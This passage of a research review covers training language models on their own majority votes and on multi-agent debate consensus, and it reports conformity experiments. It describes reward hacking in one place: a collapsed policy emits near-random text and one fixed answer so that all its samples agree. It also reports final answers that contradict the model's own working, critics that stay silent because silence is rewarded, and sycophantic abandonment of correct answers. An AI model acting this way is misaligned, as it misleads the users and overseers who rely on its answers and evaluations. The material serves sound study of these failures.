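The policy's errors and the judge's are most closely linked when the policy supplies its own labels. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, and each solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise.

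Suppose a policy, asked where Einstein was born, answers New York 45% of the time, Ulm 40% and Munich 15%. New York will usually win the vote, so training on this question alone makes the policy say New York more often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this process drives the probability of the initially most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

On two training sets, the method matched the peak accuracy of training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The collapsed policy wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees agreement.

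*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clearer example from science questions. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 as its final answer to a physics problem about a wheel. Both answers earned full reward because all the model's other attempts also ended in 0. These experiments measured correctness and did not test what the model believed, but a final answer that contradicts the model's own working also looks like a failure of honesty.

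Shafayat and colleagues found that taking the majority labels from a frozen copy of the original model kept training stable and produced similar accuracy. The adaptive signal was less reliable here because it changed with the policy without gaining any outside information. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that performance fell sharply when three Qwen models were trained on majority votes, and that also using rephrased questions kept voting accuracy stable.

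The argument from a single question doesn't explain why majority labels work as well as they do, but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each training step adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels do lasting damage only if they push the model in the same direction. If 77 labels in a batch of 256 are wrong and each pushes with a strength of 1, the combined push is about √77, or 9, when their directions are unrelated, compared with 77 when they all push the same way.

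On five models, the average update from majority labels pointed in the same direction as the update from correct labels, within the margin of error. In one model's first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Randomly reversing 30% of the correct labels didn't change the direction of the update. The direction did change when the same share was reversed by a common rule, which picked the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. Over a full training run, correct labels still gave better results than majority labels.

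This account also fits the collapse, because once a policy answers 0 to everything, its errors are the same on every question and can no longer cancel out. By the same reasoning, a critic that misses scattered errors should harm training less than one that misses the same kind of error every time, though Wilson and colleagues didn't test critics.

### Making the critic more independent

A critic from a different model family avoids the extra leniency that models show towards their own mistakes, but it can still share the errors common to most models. If switching families lowered the error correlation ρ from 0.6 to 0.3, with both models still wrong on 20% of questions, the critic would miss 44% of the policy's errors instead of 68%. Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee a lower ρ. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same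 wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Developers therefore need to measure how similar the models' errors are.

A critic initialized as a copy of the policy starts with the same blind spots, so separate weights aren't enough. It needs an outside signal, such as *RLAC*'s validator, to learn what it is missing. Keeping the critic's context separate takes fewer resources, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that it can help, at least with essays.

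Outside evidence from a reliable source can expose an error that no change of model would. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge read an answer three times and found nothing wrong. The error showed only when someone compared the answer with a passage the judge hadn't seen. A critic with access to the passage could have quoted it, and the judge could have checked the quotation.

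A developer can measure how many of the policy's errors the critic misses by auditing it on questions with known answers. If the policy is wrong on 100 of 500 audited questions, the developer can estimate the critic's miss rate to within about 9 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a miss rate of 68% from one of 20%. The audit has to continue during training because the policy's errors change. Even a small set can be useful. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used it to stop training near peak accuracy.

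An audit can also help show why a critic stayed silent. The developer could give the same wrong answers to a fresh copy of the critic, outside the debate, and ask whether each is correct. If the copy finds faults that the critic did not report in the debate, the reward for silence is a likely cause. If the copy misses them too, the critic probably cannot detect them, although training could also have left it with a habit of approving answers. Such an audit cannot cover questions whose answers nobody knows, and it would miss a false belief shared by the policy, the critic and the people who wrote the answer key.

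## Conformity when several models discuss an answer

In a multi-agent discussion, several models exchange and revise answers to a question, and the answer most of them give at the end becomes the group's answer. Unlike a judged debate, a discussion doesn't reward any model for disagreeing. Agreement alone doesn't show whether the answer is right. Almost all the evidence on these discussions concerns correctness or agreement, and very little concerns honesty.

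### How a discussion works

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. Each copy of a model first answers alone. It then receives the other copies' answers, with an instruction to use them as advice and give an updated response. This exchange repeats for a set number of rounds.

One problem was to find the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly answered 595, and another answered 225. After reading the correct solution, the second copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

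The main experiments used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds.

| Method | Arithmetic | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One copy that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Vote of several copies, no discussion | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Discussion | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Discussion also raised accuracy from 66.0% to 73.8% on biographies of computer scientists and from 63.9% to 71.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Those two comparisons don't include a vote, so the gains may have come from having several answers rather than from discussing them. On grade-school mathematics, discussion's lead over voting was about as large as the margin of error.

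Du and colleagues found that the group sometimes reached the right answer even when every copy started with a wrong one, which a vote on those first answers could never do. They also found the copies rather "agreeable" and suspected that instruction tuning or RLHF was the cause. Prompts that made the copies more likely to keep their own answers led to longer discussions and better final answers.

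### How a correct minority gives way

Suppose three copies of a model say where Einstein was born. Two answer New York and the third answers Ulm, which it considers 80% likely, with New York as the only alternative. It then reads the other two answers. If it assumes that each of the others is right 70% of the time, it should multiply its own belief by the chance of seeing those replies:

| | Own belief | First reply | Second reply | Product | Share |
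|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulm | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.072 | 42% |
| New York | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.098 | 58% |

The third copy now favours New York and changes its answer. The other two have each read one reply for New York and one for Ulm, which cancel out, so they stay with New York. After one round, all three copies give the same wrong answer.

The mistake is counting the two replies as separate evidence. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors before they discuss anything. If the two always erred together, their replies would count as only one piece of evidence, and the third copy would still give Ulm a 63% chance.

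Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, model discussion with a more general version of this calculation. A model infers the idea behind a question, and each reply it reads multiplies the weight of the ideas that fit that reply. They prove that as similar replies accumulate, their shared idea determines the next answer, regardless of the question or the other replies. In the Einstein example, the third copy would have to start with a probability above 84.5% for Ulm to keep that answer against two opponents, and above 98.6% against five.

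They also prove that the expected accuracy of the final answers falls as more of the models share a misconception. Adding models is unlikely to help if the models learned from similar data. The proofs assume that replies affect a model only through the idea it infers from them, and the result about similar replies applies as the number of those replies grows without limit. Experiments are needed to measure how often real models conform in small groups.

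The transcript wouldn't show whether the third copy had come to believe the answer was New York or only said so to fit in, so we couldn't use it to tell whether the new answer was honest.

### How often models change a correct answer

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) adapts Solomon Asch's experiments on people, in which a participant hears others give the same wrong answer before replying. Its test, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, which the model answers after six scripted peers. The conformity rate is the share of questions that the model gets right alone but wrong after reading the peers' answers.

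| Model | Peers give a wrong answer | Peers are right for five rounds, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 95.3% | 79.4% |

Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o were much easier to mislead when their peers had a record of correct answers. The conformity rate includes answers that would have changed on a second attempt anyway, so the lower figures may overstate the peers' influence.

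Weng and colleagues also asked two models to explain 514 of the answers they had changed. Acknowledgment of the group's influence appeared in 160 of 254 explanations from Llama 3 70B, but in only 7 of 260 from Qwen2 72B. In one case, Llama's reasoning led to the right answer, but its final choice was wrong. These explanations are the closest thing here to evidence about honesty, but a model's account of why it changed its answer may be inaccurate.

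In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B discuss questions in groups of three. Unlike scripted peers, these models could change their answers. The researchers compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion, using five samples of 100 questions from each test.

| Group | Common-sense questions | MMLU | Grade-school mathematics |
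|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% to 74.8% | 81.4% to 82.2% | 94.0% to 94.4% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% to 50.2% | 51.8% to 43.6% | 82.6% to 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% to 46.8% | 40.0% to 28.0% | 61.0% to 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% to 65.4% | 57.8% to 63.4% | 86.8% to 90.2% |

Discussion lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in all ten groups tested and on MMLU in seven of them, but raised accuracy on mathematics in six. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, though the largest losses are not. Discussion may have done less harm in mathematics because a reader can check a calculation.

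Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to do so when no other model agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues then told the models they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. This didn't significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tried to measure how much of this is sycophancy between models, meaning agreement without independent reasoning. They had GPT-5-mini rate the sycophancy of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B from 0 to 100. On common-sense questions, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with how often models abandoned a correct position. Part of that correlation comes from the rating method, because they told GPT-5-mini to look for answers changed to match the others.

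On common-sense questions, pairs of models did worse after discussion than the better model did alone. On a harder version of MMLU, groups of three beat the best single model. Three copies of Qwen scored 72.1%, compared with 66.5% for one. But that comparison again leaves out a simple vote, which might have produced the same gain.

### Why voting may account for the gain

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made the missing comparison on seven tests in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of a model and letting each copy read all the others' answers.

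| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting's lead on Qwen comes entirely from a test of simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. On the other six tests, both methods average about 73%, so the extra computation for discussion still isn't justified.

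The paper explains the result by treating a model's belief as a set of counts. Suppose a model starts with six counts for Ulm and four for New York, so it gives Ulm a 60% chance. It then reads five answers, its own included, and adds one count for each. If all five say Ulm, its belief rises to 11 out of 15, or 73%. If none do, it falls to 6 out of 15, or 40%.

The other models are copies with the same 60% belief, so on average three of the five answers say Ulm. The expected new belief is

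$$\frac{6+3}{10+5} = 60\%$$

which is where it began. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. Individual discussions can move towards the truth or away from it, but the two movements cancel out on average, however many rounds there are.

Voting does better than a single model because the models make separate errors. If five models are each right 60% of the time and err independently, at least three are right 68% of the time. In a discussion, this gain depends on how the models respond to one another.

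| What the models do | Average model is right | Vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 68% |
| All adopt the majority's answer | 68% | 68% |
| Come to agree, with average accuracy unchanged | 60% | 60% |

Copying the majority breaks the martingale, because all the models end up giving the majority's answer even if the majority was small. This makes each model more accurate when the majority is usually right, but a vote at the start would have been just as accurate. If each model is right only 40% of the time, copying the majority lowers its accuracy to 32%. The last row may explain how discussion can make the final vote worse without making any individual model less accurate on average.

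Choi and colleagues report that the copies' average accuracy barely changed across rounds, as the theory predicts. They then had each copy keep its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. With Qwen and two rounds, this raised the average score after discussion from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the score for voting without discussion.

The martingale result holds only if each model's belief equals the average belief of the models it reads. Identical copies meet this condition at the start of the discussion. A strong model in a group of weak ones does not, so on average their replies lower its belief in the correct answer, while its replies raise theirs.

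The argument also assumes that every answer counts equally, whatever reasoning comes with it. But a correct solution can be easier to recognise than to find, as in the problem about gems, and then right answers persuade more copies than wrong ones do. When the experimenters locked in every correct answer as soon as a copy gave it, accuracy on a logic test after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. A convincing argument for a wrong answer has the opposite effect. In Wynn and colleagues' groups, harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones, so discussion did lower the models' average accuracy. The martingale is therefore better understood as a neutral baseline than as a rule that all discussions follow.

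Other comparisons also give little support to the early gains. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five discussion methods on nine benchmarks and found that none consistently beat simpler ways of using a single model, even when given more computing power.

### Agreement without persuasion

Two experiments from 2026 separate the influence of peers from the effect of answering again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five GPT-4o agents questions on which they had disagreed. In a control where the agents reconsidered without seeing their peers' answers, they changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers that stayed the same in the control, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer when the agents could see their peers' answers. These changes made up about 18% of all answers, half the share that changed in the control.

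Individual agents became more accurate when they saw each other's full reasoning. But a vote taken after this exchange was no more accurate than a vote after each agent had reconsidered alone, and the exchange used 57% more tokens.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from different companies, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, decide whether programs were correct. The models were unanimous on 39.5% of the programs before any exchange and on 95.2% after one round of reading each other's verdicts and reasons, but the group's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% switched to the majority verdict.

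Shu then repeated the round with less information and measured how much of the rise in unanimity remained.

| What the models saw before deciding again | Share of the rise reproduced |
|---|---|
| Nothing from peers | 79.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts, no reasons | 91.5% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 69% |

Most of the convergence therefore happened without any peers, and adding the peers' arguments had little effect beyond showing their verdicts alone. About the same number of verdicts changed in every version, so the peers mainly affected the direction of the changes. Even when the displayed verdicts were random, 89.5% of the changes were toward the majority of those displayed.

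The disagreement lost during the exchange had been useful. Before the exchange, at least one model dissented on about two-thirds of the group's errors, but after three rounds every wrong decision was unanimous. Shu also tried replacing one model's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of its tests. This corrected the majority in 8 of 2,037 trials before the exchange, but never changed the outcome after one round.

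These figures come from the 291 of 600 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round. The models disagreed much more about the excluded programs, so the exact percentages may not hold for the hardest cases. None of the discussion experiments used the strongest models of 2026.

### Training on the consensus

Du and colleagues suggested using discussions as training data, so that a model could improve itself in a loop. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) does this with a method called MACA. Copies of a model discuss a question, and training then favours responses that agree with their consensus, with no outside check on the answer.

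The paper reports gains of 23.7% in accuracy on MATH and 27.6% in self-consistency on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy also rose by 16.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and by 11.6% on common-sense questions, although MACA didn't train on either test. The accuracy gains suggest that the consensus was right often enough to be useful.

Self-consistency measures how reliably a model gives the same answer, right or wrong. Like training on majority votes, training on the consensus reinforces whichever answer wins. If the consensus were correct on most questions, this training could raise average accuracy while making the model more certain of its remaining mistakes.

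A developer could check for this by counting, before and after training, the questions with known answers to which the model gives the same wrong answer every time. None of the gains the paper lists is based on this count. The collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' training on majority votes shows why the check matters.

Discussion also makes it harder to filter out bad labels. Training only on programs where Shu's models agreed before discussion would have excluded about two-thirds of the wrong labels, but also most of the data. After three rounds of discussion, the same filter would have removed none of the wrong labels. For future work, the MACA paper suggests using different kinds of models, weighting votes by confidence and making better use of minority answers.

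### Remedies

Hiding the models' identities stops a model from deferring to a well-known model, but it can still follow the majority. Shu's models converged even though their peers were anonymous and appeared in random order.

Models' independent first answers are more useful than the ones they give after discussion, and nearly every experiment already collects them. A developer who keeps only the final consensus loses this benefit. Shu recommends running any outside check before the models see each other's answers or even reconsider their own. Recording the first vote takes no extra work, and the margin of that vote gives some indication of how far to trust the group.

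Assigned dissent has had mixed results. Larger majorities generally produced more conformity in Weng and colleagues' tests, but adding a single dissenter raised Qwen2 72B's conformity rate from about 30% to 40%. Yao and colleagues gave debaters personalities ranging from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker" and recommend mixing them. On common-sense questions, two copies of Qwen did worst when both were peacemakers, while a Qwen and a Llama did best when both were troublemakers. The best settings, at 83.9% and 82.1%, fell short of the 85.5% that Qwen scored alone. Assigning dissent also works against honesty, because a model told to disagree may have to argue against an answer it believes.

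Asking a model to double-check its answer has an equally unpredictable effect on conformity. When peers had earned the model's trust and then misled it, the request lowered Llama 3 70B's conformity rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2 72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%.

Mixing different models has some theoretical support. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) compares a group of models to a magnet, whose particles line up when they influence each other strongly enough and random motion is weak. Similarly, a small initial bias can become the whole group's position once conformity passes a threshold. Mixed groups were less prone to this in the paper's experiments. But the mixture has to be chosen with care, since weaker members made several of Wynn and colleagues' groups perform worse.

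Estornell and Liu propose showing the models only the replies that differ most from one another. In the Einstein example, the third copy would then see one reply for New York instead of two and keep its answer. They prove that this makes a shared misconception less likely to prevail when at least half the models hold it, and they report better results on four tests. The rule could also give a rare wrong answer too much influence.

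Weighting votes by confidence could let a well-informed minority win. A standard weight is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's confidence. One model that is 95% sure of Ulm gets a weight of 2.94 and outvotes two that are 70% sure of New York, which get 0.85 each. If those two also claim 95%, New York wins easily. The method therefore depends on calibration, but Damani and colleagues found that a policy trained with RLVR claimed almost complete confidence in everything it said. Weighted voting among such models gives nearly the same results as ordinary voting.

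*Minority Sentinel* (2026) studies when a minority answer should replace the majority's. Shu reports that a language model that read the whole discussion was right in only 42.7% of the cases where it overrode the majority, so it did more harm than good. A cautious classifier trained for the task was right in 81.2% of its overrides.
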